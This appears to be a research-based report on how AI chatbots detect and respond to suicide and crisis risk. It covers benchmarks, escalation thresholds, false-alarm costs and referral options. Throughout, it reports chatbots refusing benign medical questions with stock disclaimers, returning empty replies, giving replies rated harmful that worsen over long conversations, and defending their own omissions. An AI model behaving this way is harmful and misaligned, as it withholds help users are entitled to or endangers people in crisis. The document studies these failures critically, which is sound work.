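If the facts already justify "now", the assistant should advise emergency help before it asks anything else. This applies, for example, when someone can't be woken, is struggling to breathe, has taken an overdose or has suddenly become weak on one side. Further questions should help the user stay safe until help arrives, such as whether someone can stay with them and unlock the door.

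The same approach would be wrong for every vague symptom. In one run of the case of a man with stomach pain, a model began warning of a heart attack when it learned that he was 60, before it knew where the pain was or how bad. One or two questions would have given it a better basis for choosing between that warning and a milder response.

Users may also mention a dangerous plan in passing, and the assistant should respond to it before asking its next question. The man with stomach pain wrote "im foing to drink and sleep". One model interpreted "drink" as drinking water and replied that small sips were a good idea. When given the instruction, which also told it to look out for unsafe plans, the same model advised him against drinking alcohol and going to sleep.

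### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

Many people fear that asking about suicide could give someone the idea. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a survey in which 65% of research ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

The evidence doesn't support the fear that asking about suicide causes harm. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking. *What's the harm in asking?* pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who were not, and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-harm or distress. The strongest evidence came from randomised trials, whose risk of bias was low or unclear. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not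 increase suicidal thoughts* describes a 2026 study that repeatedly screened children, including some who had already had suicidal thoughts.

A non-significant average effect can't rule out harm to a few people, and these results may not carry over fully to questions asked by software. But not asking can also leave risk unnoticed. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tested models that judged from people's written answers how much help they needed. The models did better when the researchers had explicitly asked about suicide, because people often don't bring it up themselves. An assistant that has seen a risk signal should therefore ask, but this finding doesn't imply that it should ask every user.

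### Chatbots notice the risk but often don't ask

VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked its scores against clinicians' judgements. Language models played ten adult users with different levels of risk and openness in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot detected the risk and whether it asked about it.

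The clinicians agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha 0.77). A GPT-4o judge using the same scoring guide agreed slightly better with their majority view (0.81). The judge was less dependable for the worst replies. Depending on the model used as the judge, it matched 77% to 85% of the ratings in which clinicians considered a reply potentially very harmful.

| Serious failure | Share of clinicians' ratings |
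|---|---|
| Missed the signs of risk | 1.5% |
| Did not ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe | 53.3% |
| Gave no specific round-the-clock crisis service | 15.2% |

The chatbots nearly always detected that something was wrong, but in about half the ratings they had failed to establish how serious it was. A chatbot that gives out a helpline number without asking questions can miss an overdose the user has already taken, even if its reply looks cautious. The scoring guide also marks chatbots down, though less severely, for repeating safety questions when nothing suggests that the risk has risen.

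All the clinicians had trained together and worked for Spring Health, which developed the test and employs the researchers, so outside clinicians might agree less. The simulated users were also not always as guarded as intended. Clinicians' ratings of how openly these users discussed their thoughts matched the instructions only 37% of the time. Real users who hide more than the simulated ones did would be harder to assess.

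### How risk builds up over many messages

Several weak signs can add up to a strong one. For example, a user might write on Monday that everyone would be better off without them, ask on Wednesday how to find their dog a new home by the weekend, and ask for help with a will today. Each of the two requests would be ordinary on its own.

A likelihood ratio expresses how much more often people in danger write a certain message than other people do. With independent signs, the calculation is

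odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Using invented figures, a starting risk of 1 in 1,000 and ratios of 20 for Monday's message, 4 for the dog and 3 for the will give odds of 240 to 999, a probability of about 19%. Without Monday's message, the probability would be about 1%. But the signs may not be independent. If the user is moving abroad, the move would explain both the dog and the will, and multiplying their ratios would overstate the danger. The assistant can ask what prompted the changes, and should also ask directly about suicide because of Monday's message.

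A long conversation can also become more dangerous because of the assistant's own replies. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested this with 30 simulated users. Each had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or a risky plan approved. One depressed user, described in the paper's supplement, was meant to pass off serious distress as ordinary stress. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which made 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A language model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

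Scores rose as conversations went on, fastest for mania and psychosis. The conversations fell into four patterns: low scores throughout, a gradual rise, an early rise that persisted, and a rise followed by recovery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.0), followed by GPT-5 (3.0), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok.

In 482 conversations, the researchers then replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one. The chatbot's later replies were also safer, by about 0.4 points on average, and the difference lasted for at least five exchanges. The effect is modest, but it supports correcting a bad reply early instead of waiting for an obvious crisis.

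The simulated users were told to provoke failures, so these scores don't measure how often ordinary users receive harmful replies. The simulated users' persistence may also account for some of the rise over time. The scores for individual replies are uncertain too. When 27 clinicians rated a sample, the correlation between two clinicians was only 0.41, and between a clinician and the judge it was 0.49. As in the single-message study, Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings and has financial ties to some of the researchers.

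Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, wrote 2,160 scenarios based on 18 reported cases of harm and had four models respond as each user's condition worsened. Of the replies a GPT-5-mini judge classified, it labeled 37% as making matters worse. But it processed each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could have misclassified replies that depended on that context.

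### Notes that carry over between chats

An assistant with no record of earlier conversations can't connect Monday's message with today's request about a will. In May 2026, OpenAI announced "safety summaries" for ChatGPT, which are short notes meant to make that connection. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help with a physical illness that worsens over several chats. OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time" but hasn't said how long.

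The company reports these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Across separate conversations | 39% | 52% |
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |

OpenAI ran these tests itself on deliberately difficult cases and published no starting rates. If the figures are relative improvements, a gain of 39% could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 20% to about 28%. The results don't show how many real users the notes have helped.

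The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained mistakes. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. That is reassuring for most people, but an average over everyday chats is weak evidence about the few users who have an alarming note on file.

Suppose a user mentioned suicidal thoughts in March, the assistant saved a note about it, and in May the user asks which painkiller is best for a headache. If the assistant gives a helpline number and refuses to discuss medicines because of the note, it has raised a false alarm over an ordinary request. The user may also learn never to mention suicidal thoughts again. A note should give the assistant a reason to ask how the person is now, but it shouldn't set today's urgency level by itself. Notes should also expire, and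 users should be able to correct them. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a way for users to correct notes.

Some users will object to any such note. It may describe a personal crisis, and they may not know it exists. Other privacy features don't necessarily help. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, reports that locking a conversation hides it from the user's history and search but doesn't change how OpenAI stores it or uses it for training. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), outside contractors review anonymised conversations that may still show some sensitive details.

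A short note is less intrusive than a full transcript, but the company has to keep something if a later chat is to take account of an earlier one. Developers can at least specify how long they will keep it. In *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*, Dmytro Syzov (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic set a 30-day limit for the sessions it keeps from its most capable models. He also describes an OpenAI service that looks for misuse across several conversations without storing the data of selected business customers. It is unclear whether something similar could work for a person in distress, whose danger may last for weeks.

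### When should the urgency level come down?

One credible sign is enough to raise the risk level, but the assistant should lower it only after learning a fact that removes the reason for concern. The fact may show that the assistant misunderstood, as when "my pills" turn out to be the usual dose of vitamins. It may also show that the danger has passed or that someone is dealing with it.

The table follows an invented user. On Tuesday evening, the user wrote that they had a plan and intended to kill themselves that night, so their urgency level was "now".

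| What happens next | Level |
|---|---|
| They stop replying | Now |
| They change the subject to football | Now, and the assistant asks again |
| They write "forget it, I was being dramatic" | Now, until they answer direct questions about their intent and what they have done |
| They say that they no longer intend to act, have done nothing to harm themselves, and their sister has taken away what they planned to use and is staying the night | Within 24 to 48 hours |
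| On Friday they say that they saw a crisis team, have a safety plan and another appointment, and have no intention of acting | Routine |

In the fourth row, the change in the user's intent and the removal of the means justify a lower level. Having the sister there makes the night safer, but it wouldn't be enough if the user still intended to act. The level doesn't drop straight to "routine", because suicidal intent can return quickly and no clinician has seen the user yet. By Friday, "routine" means keeping the appointment they already have.

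The passage of time alone is weak evidence that the danger is over. If the user comes back on Friday and asks for a pasta recipe, they evidently survived Tuesday night but may still have the plan. The assistant can help with the recipe and ask once how they have been since Tuesday. If they answer that they are safe and have seen someone, it should not keep asking unless something new suggests danger.

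## What do missed emergencies and false alarms cost, and where should thresholds lie?

An assistant that stops asking about suicide too early may miss someone who still has a plan, while one that keeps asking will bother many people who are safe. Changing the cut-off usually reduces one error and increases the other. Weilnhammer and colleagues saw the same trade-off between chatbots. To choose a cut-off deliberately, a developer needs to know how much harm each error does.

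### What a missed emergency costs

The clearest evidence comes from ambulance crews, who decide at the scene whether an injured patient needs a trauma centre, a hospital that keeps surgeons and blood ready for severe injuries. Researchers can check the records later. *Under-Triage and Over-Triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients* (2022), a systematic review of North American crews' rules, describes a study of seriously injured people aged 65 and over. Crews first took nearly 26% of them to hospitals that weren't trauma centres, and this group had nearly twice as many deaths in the first two or three days as correctly triaged patients. The study didn't adjust for other differences between the groups, so the choice of hospital may not explain all the extra deaths.

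Most missed emergencies do not end in disaster. In *Trauma Team Activation*, Schellenberg reports that only 14% of the patients under-triaged at one trauma centre over a year died in hospital or needed emergency surgery or an urgent procedure to stop bleeding. When developers estimate the harm from a miss, they should use the average across all misses, which include a few disasters and many cases with little or no lasting damage.

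Crisis lines have also missed emergencies. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) recounts a study by Mishara and colleagues, who monitored calls to American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004. In 33 of the calls, a suicide attempt was already under way. Counsellors sent emergency services in six of these cases and began no rescue in ten, while eight callers changed their minds. In response, the 988 Lifeline's predecessor wrote its guidelines on imminent risk. In a 2012 study, counsellors sent emergency services to 77% of callers with an attempt in progress. The later study relied on forms that counsellors filled in, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, and neither shows how many callers died.

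An assistant can do more harm by giving wrong advice than by failing to notice a danger. A man with chest pain who plans to go to hospital tonight may still go if the assistant only answers his question about antacids, but he may abandon the plan if it tells him to see his doctor on Thursday.

### What a false alarm costs

False alarms use up help that other people need. Schellenberg cites an estimate that over-triage of injured patients cost more than $130 million, and warns that too many over-triaged patients can overwhelm a hospital and make care worse for everyone. Enough over-triage therefore causes some of the same delays as under-triage.

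A helpline message takes little effort to send, but it can still do harm. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the respondents. One man had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He felt patronised and began to wonder what the company might do with the information he had shared.

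Another man lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could easily act when ChatGPT told him to seek help. The advice made him angry, but he later decided that it had been right. A user's annoyance is therefore weak evidence that an alarm was false. On average, the survey's respondents also rated the long-term effects of a chatbot's refusals as better than the short-term ones (4.07 compared with 3.49 on a seven-point scale), but most of the scenarios they rated came from online complaints.

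Some users turn to an assistant because they don't want to call anyone. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and a third had chosen the chatbot because they feared that people would judge them. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that a teenager who opens up for the first time and receives a standard helpline message may feel dismissed and not try again. This is plausible, but the article gives it as an example and doesn't measure how often it happens.

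Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) points out that many users will refuse this referral at first, and that current laws and safety tests don't specify what a chatbot should do next.

### Sending help without consent

An unwanted visit from the police or an ambulance does far more harm than an unwanted message. The best figures on how often crisis lines lead to such visits come from Lifeline centres that reported their data to the network's administrator. Drapeau gives separate totals for the national back-up centres, which take calls that local centres can't answer.

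| | Reporting centres, October 2019 to September 2023 | National back-up centres, June 2019 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Emergency services sent with the person's agreement | 16,779 | 10,125 |
| Emergency services sent without it | 16,402 | 7,281 |
| Emergency services sent, person not found | 5,578 | 2,051 |
| All of these, as a share of calls | 2.0% | 1.7% |
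| Sent without agreement, as a share of imminent-risk calls | 24.8% | 19.2% |

The 988 Lifeline tells the public that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services and that over half of those dispatches happen with consent. In these data, the second claim depends on how you count people who were never found, because centres didn't record whether they had agreed. Across both groups of centres, 53% of dispatches had consent excluding those cases and 46% including them.

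In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police, and 40% that someone would force them to go to hospital. These fears are more realistic for callers whom counsellors judge to be at imminent risk than the overall rate of 2% suggests. Their chance of an involuntary dispatch is roughly one in four or five, and they are the people a crisis line most needs to reach. The figure is an estimate because centres counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately.

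Counsellors also seem to apply very different thresholds. In 2007 data from four centres, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Some of the gap may reflect different callers. When a relative or friend had made the call, centres sent emergency services without the agreement of the person at risk more often than with it, perhaps because the counsellor had no chance to persuade that person.

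Goldman, Elser and colleagues (2025) examined 3,538 calls that Georgia's crisis line transferred to 911 between 2016 and 2018. Danger to the caller was the reason for 58% of the transfers. Of the callers, 53% were Black, and the reasons for transfer differed by race. Comparing these callers with everyone who used the line would show whether counsellors were more likely to transfer Black callers.

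People who have used crisis lines often don't want emergency services involved. WFYI's *Emergency interventions, lack of consent raised as issues with 988* (2024) reports on a study by Trans Lifeline, a peer support line for transgender people that opposes sending emergency services without consent. Nearly 90% of participants had not wanted any contact with emergency services, and 80% had not wanted to go to hospital. The 988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges that such contact can be "traumatic and dangerous" for some people and affects some communities more than others. It still allows emergency services to be sent without consent because some people in mortal danger can't or won't agree to help.

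None of these figures measure how many lives the dispatches saved or how many people they hurt. According to CBS News, the data on involuntary rescues also don't distinguish between police and paramedics.

### Involuntary admission and later silence

A police visit can lead to a stay in a psychiatric ward. In Pennsylvania, police usually take the person to an emergency department, where a doctor decides whether to admit them against their will for up to five days. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied these decisions in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Patients there are assigned to doctors almost at random, and some doctors admit people much more readily than others, so the researchers could compare similar patients whose doctors made different decisions.

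| Within three months of the evaluation | Baseline | With involuntary admission |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Admission appears to have nearly doubled the harms it was supposed to prevent. This may be partly because employment and earnings fell after admission, and more people who hadn't recently used a homeless shelter began to use one.

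*FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization* says the result applies only to judgement calls, where doctors might disagree about admission. The result doesn't show that admission harms patients whom every doctor would admit. The findings are preliminary and come from one county. But judgement calls may be common. According to *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, 46 of the 424 doctors admitted everyone they evaluated, while one admitted only 11%.

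Many people fear that a bad experience of this kind will make patients hide their thoughts. Aftab, LaGrotta and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance*, surveyed 62 patients who were leaving a psychiatric ward or had been on one in the previous six months. Since their stay, 36% were less likely to tell their psychiatrist about thoughts of self-harm, and another 36% were more likely to. The survey is weak evidence about coercion because most of these patients had agreed to their admission. Few patients chose to answer, and those who did mostly had a good relationship with their psychiatrist, which weakens the evidence further.

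Fear can also stop people who have never been in hospital from disclosing suicidal thoughts. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care* cites research in which men hid such thoughts from their doctors because they feared immediate hospitalisation, while young people worried about losing their privacy. A developer could easily overlook this problem, because if users stop mentioning suicide, the number of flags falls and the assistant appears to have become safer.

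### How trauma surgeons chose their trade-off

The American College of Surgeons accepts under-triage of up to 5% of seriously injured patients and expects over-triage of about 25% to 35% in return. It tolerates more over-triage because a badly injured patient in the wrong hospital may die, while sending a mildly injured patient to a trauma centre mostly wastes resources.

Trauma systems rarely meet both targets. In one study reported in *Under-Triage and Over-Triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients*, crews under-triaged 33.8% of seriously injured patients and over-triaged 12.2% of the others. When researchers applied the written rules strictly to the same patients' records, under-triage fell to 8.9% but over-triage rose to 64.2%.

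Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients are seriously injured. Strict use of the rules would send about 25 more of the seriously injured to a trauma centre, along with 468 more patients who didn't need one. That is about 19 unnecessary trips for each serious injury the crews would otherwise have missed, so the change is worthwhile only if missing a serious injury is at least 19 times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

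Developers shouldn't copy the surgeons' percentages. If ChatGPT wrongly alarmed 30% of 800 million weekly users, that would be 240 million people. Developers could still publish a target for each type of error, as the surgeons did, and explain why they chose it. Outsiders could then criticise the targets and check whether developers had met them.

### Deriving the action threshold

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single user. Let p be the probability that the user is in the kind of danger that an action could prevent. Let B be the harm that the action would avert if they are in danger, and H the harm it would do if they are not. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

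p × B > (1 − p) × H

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives p × B > H − p × H. Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so nobody has to measure either in absolute terms.

| B compared with H | Action threshold | False alarms per true case at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
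| 99 times as large | 1% | 99 |
| 19 times as large | 5% | 19 |
| 4 times as large | 20% | 4 |
| Equal | 50% | 1 |

A helpline message and a call to the police need different thresholds, even when the danger is the same. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a helpline message averts 99 units of harm for someone in danger and does 1 unit of harm to someone who isn't, while a police visit averts 400 units and does 100. On average, the message does more good than harm when the probability of danger is above 1%, but the police visit does so only above 20%. The visit has a higher threshold despite its larger benefit because a mistaken visit does much more harm.

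B must include the chance that the action fails and any harm it does to people who really are in danger. If a police visit would frighten a suicidal man into acting sooner, B could be negative, and no probability of danger would justify the visit. The Allegheny County results suggest this is a practical concern, because admission increased deaths among the judgement-call patients overall.

B should also include only what the action adds beyond the next-best option. If a woman with suicidal intent has agreed to let her sister drive her to hospital, also sending police would prevent little further harm, so the threshold for sending them rises. This is one reason to try a plan the user accepts before sending anyone without consent.

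### Most flags are false when danger is rare

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Ajmani and colleagues put the number of weekly users at about 800 million, so the first estimate corresponds to about 1.2 million people a week.

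If 150 of 100,000 users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would correctly flag about 142 of them. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 99,850 users, or about 998. Its positive predictive value would be 142 / (142 + 998), or about 12%.

Now add a human reviewer who reads only the flagged conversations, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

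| Per 100,000 users | Show explicit signs | Don't show them | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 150 | 99,850 | |
| The classifier flags | About 142 | About 998 | 12% |
| The reviewer confirms | About 128 | About 50 | 72% |

The reviewer removes 95% of the false flags but also dismisses about 14 users who show explicit signs. Overall sensitivity falls to 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The two stages together miss about 22 of the 150 users, compared with about eight for the classifier alone.

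The assistant should offer the helpline message as soon as the classifier flags someone, and leave the reviewer to decide whether anything more intrusive is justified. Of the people flagged, 12% are true cases, well above the 1% threshold. Even among those the reviewer dismisses, about 14 of 963 (1.5%) are true cases, which is still above the threshold.

The 72% is the probability that a conversation the reviewer confirms contains explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the threshold for calling the police applies to the probability that the person is in immediate danger. So 72% also doesn't justify calling the police about every confirmed user, although it is far above 20%. If one in 20 users who show these signs would attempt suicide that night, the average probability of an attempt among confirmed users would be 0.72 × 0.05, or 3.6%. Someone who writes that they have already taken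 an overdose could be far above the threshold, but most other confirmed users would be below it.

### What the example assumes

The classifier's and reviewer's error rates are invented, and the example assumes they are the same for every kind of user. In practice, a classifier might detect nearly all blunt statements in English but miss many hints in other languages. The example also assumes one decision per user per week. If the classifier checks every message, users who send more messages are more likely to trigger a false alarm.

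The prevalence is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when events are this rare. For example, a detector with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag 0.1% of users. Unless OpenAI corrected for such errors, they could account for most of an estimate of 0.15%. With the same classifier and reviewer, the results would change as follows.

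| Share of users who are true cases | Positive predictive value, classifier | Positive predictive value, both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania) | 6% | 54% |
| 0.15% (OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent) | 12% | 72% |
| 0.30% (twice as common) | 22% | 84% |

The most important assumption is that the reviewer's errors are independent of the classifier's. Both could easily misclassify a realistic suicide note written for a novel. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of the false flags instead of 5%, about 200 would remain, and the positive predictive value would fall from 72% to 39%.

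Running the same model again is a poor substitute for a second reviewer, because the model will probably repeat its mistakes. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent each chatbot the same message three times, the answers were almost identical (intraclass correlation 0.97).

Review on this scale is also expensive. At 800 million users, the classifier would produce about 9 million flags a week. If each took five minutes to read, reviewers would need about 760,000 hours a week. A developer could reduce the work by raising the classifier's cut-off, but the classifier would then miss more people at risk, and reviewers would not see their messages.

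### Can anyone compare a death with an unwanted police visit?

A developer ends up using a ratio of B to H even if it declines to choose one. If it calls the police about users with a 20% chance of dying tonight and never about those with a 15% chance, it is acting as if B is between four and six times H. Some people object that a death and a frightening visit from the police are too different to measure on one scale. The ratios are rough, and a formula can make them look more precise than they are. But an unstated ratio is harder to criticise, and it may vary from one reviewer to the next, as it seems to have done between crisis centres.

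A rough range for the ratio of B to H is often enough. If one clinician thinks B is 20 times H for a helpline message and another thinks it is 500 times H, their thresholds are about 5% and 0.2%. Both would send the message to a user with a 12% chance of being suicidal, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

A stronger version of the objection is that the harms and benefits fall on different people. If police break down a novelist's door because of a false alarm, the novelist gains nothing when the same policy saves someone else's life. If police visits are more dangerous for Black users or for people with psychosis, a threshold based on the average harm will be too low for them. Many people also think an adult's refusal of help should not be treated as just another factor to weigh.

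These questions can't be settled with the formula, but a developer can limit which actions it may be used to justify. It could, for example, rule out contacting the police without consent unless someone's life is in immediate danger, even if the calculation favors doing so for lesser harms. It could also ask people who have been through an involuntary rescue to help set the ratio, since they know more about H than the engineers do. Where a mobile crisis team can go instead of the police, H is probably smaller for everyone, so sending help is justified at a lower probability.

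### What if the probabilities are wrong?

The formula requires a probability, and a model's stated confidence is a poor source for one, as Weilnhammer and colleagues showed in psychiatric tests. If a model outputs "90%" for cases that turn out to be dangerous 10% of the time, applying a 20% threshold to that figure will produce many unnecessary police calls.

A model that ranks conversations well is enough to start with, because the developer can measure the probabilities separately. The developer can sort a sample of real conversations by the model's score, divide them into bands and ask clinicians to judge each conversation without seeing its score. If the clinicians find 24 true cases among 200 conversations in a band, the developer should use 12% as the probability for that band, even if the model gave a different number. Disagreement among clinicians limits how accurate these estimates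 can be.

The sample has to reflect ordinary use. Suppose a developer tunes a model on a test set in which half the conversations are dangerous, and the model correctly gives one conversation a 90% probability of being dangerous, or odds of 9 to 1. Among ordinary users, only 0.15% are true cases, so the starting odds are about 1 to 666 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence then gives odds of 9 to 666, or a probability of about 1.3%. That is still above the threshold for showing a helpline message but far below the threshold for calling the police.

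Low thresholds are hard to check because doing so takes many conversations. If clinicians read 1,000 conversations and find ten true cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, so it could be above or below a 1% threshold. An error of this size matters little for a helpline message, since the harms and benefits nearly balance close to the threshold. The difference between 10% and 30% matters much more for a police call, so developers should spend most of their clinicians' time on the highest-scoring conversations.

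Measured probabilities also go out of date, so a developer should repeat the measurements after changing the model or its reasoning setting. Even good measurements can't show how much harm a company averted by sending help, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

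## Where should each kind of risk be sent, and who should be told?

A threshold for an action is useful only if the action helps. An assistant and its developer have eight main options, listed here from least to most intrusive.

| Action | What it requires | Who learns of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reply | A model that can calm people and ask the right questions | Nobody |
| Withhold detail | A rule about which details are dangerous | Nobody |
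| Switch to another model | A better model and software to choose when to use it | Nobody |
| Suggest a helpline | A working number for the user's country | A counsellor, if the user calls |
| Hand over to a live counsellor | A service with free staff, and the user's agreement | A counsellor |
| Send to human review | Trained staff who can read the chat soon | The developer's staff |
| Tell a relative or friend | Contact details, and ideally consent given in advance | Someone the user knows |
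| Send an emergency service | The person's location | An ambulance crew or the police |

The assistant can use any of these routes first. If someone has taken an overdose, for example, it should urge them to call an ambulance in its first reply.

### Changing the reply

In August 2025, OpenAI described a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have treated this as play and asked curious questions. OpenAI wanted it to explain that going without sleep is dangerous and to recommend rest first.

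Assistants are better at avoiding harmful replies than at calming a crisis. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and decided on a checklist for each conversation, and three language models graded the final replies against it. With criteria weighted by importance, the median model met 94.5% of those for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation. The best model reached 74.6% on de-escalation. Overall scores were nearly the same whether the user was planning to harm themselves or already doing it.

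An assistant can also give a partial answer, such as explaining that two medicines are dangerous together but leaving out the amounts. This can delay someone, but a determined user may find the details elsewhere or get round the refusal. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) cites the writer Django Ellenhorn, who described doing so while suicidal. Clinicians have good reason to keep firearms and other means away from suicidal patients, but it doesn't follow that withholding information works as well.

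Withholding the whole reply is riskier. One model that Rein and colleagues tested returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user's distress was escalating, but only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning a suicide. A test that rewards refusals would have scored every empty reply as a success.

The third option, switching models, requires no action from the user. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* describes a router that redirects sensitive conversations in real time. The choice of model matters, since overall scores on DistressBench ranged from 41.2% to 88.4%. But the top model also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words, which someone in crisis may not read in full. It fell to seventh place when the researchers adjusted for length.

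### Do chatbots refer people, and do people go?

In October 2026, TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots spot distress well but frequently fail to refer users to help. The research it described was almost certainly DistressBench. In that benchmark, models missed at least one recommended step, such as naming the right crisis service, in 35.3% of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

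Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete cases and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no human help, which is about 2% of the conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis (0.353 × 0.055). Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, misread the 35% figure as the share of conversations in which models gave no referral.

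The scoring was strict because it counted only the final reply. In 21% of the incomplete cases with several messages, the model had earlier suggested a route to help but left it out of its final reply. A user might remember the earlier advice, but someone who has become more desperate since then needs to hear it again.

Some omissions also reflect a disagreement about what good care is. When the researchers showed models a reply that included a step their own had left out, the models usually chose their own. Of their explanations about missing resources, 39.4% argued that leaving the step out was right. Those arguments may sometimes have been right, since the researchers found only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

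Specialised mental health chatbots don't necessarily handle crises better. In a published test, none of 29 met the full standard for responding to a crisis, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page from the maker of a wellbeing app.

Much less is known about what people do after a referral. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, an American charity, is uncertain who follows through and whether the handover works. A developer could count how many users tap a helpline link, though a tap doesn't mean they spoke to anyone. The developer could also arrange for a helpline to ask callers, with their permission, whether an assistant had sent them.

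Saltz and Leibowicz compare assistants to "gatekeepers", members of the public who learn to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. Many chatbots skip the persuasion. If a user says "I'm not calling anyone", the assistant could ask why. A user who hates the telephone may be willing to text, and one who doesn't know how to begin may want help writing the first sentence.

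Developers' policies differ on whether the conversation should continue. In early 2026, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google had Gemini redirect high-risk users to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. Anthropic used a classifier to trigger a crisis banner in Claude, while OpenAI combined hotline details with calming exercises. Continuing seems better unless the assistant is making things worse, because a user who rejects the helpline has nobody to talk to if the conversation ends.

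### Handing the user to a person

In a "warm handoff", one provider connects a patient directly to the next instead of giving them a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. Those handoffs were between human providers, so the result may not apply to software.

In a warm handoff, an assistant would ask the user's permission, pass on a short summary so that the user needn't start again, and stay in the chat until a counsellor answers. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no large developer that offered direct human support in early 2026. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT.

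The main obstacle to handing users over to crisis services is a shortage of staff. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the share the company estimated in 2025, that is 1.5 million people a week. Even if only one in 20 accepted a handover, crisis services would have 75,000 more conversations a week. Developers that send people to these services should help pay for the counsellors.

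### A flag that nobody reads in time

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress.

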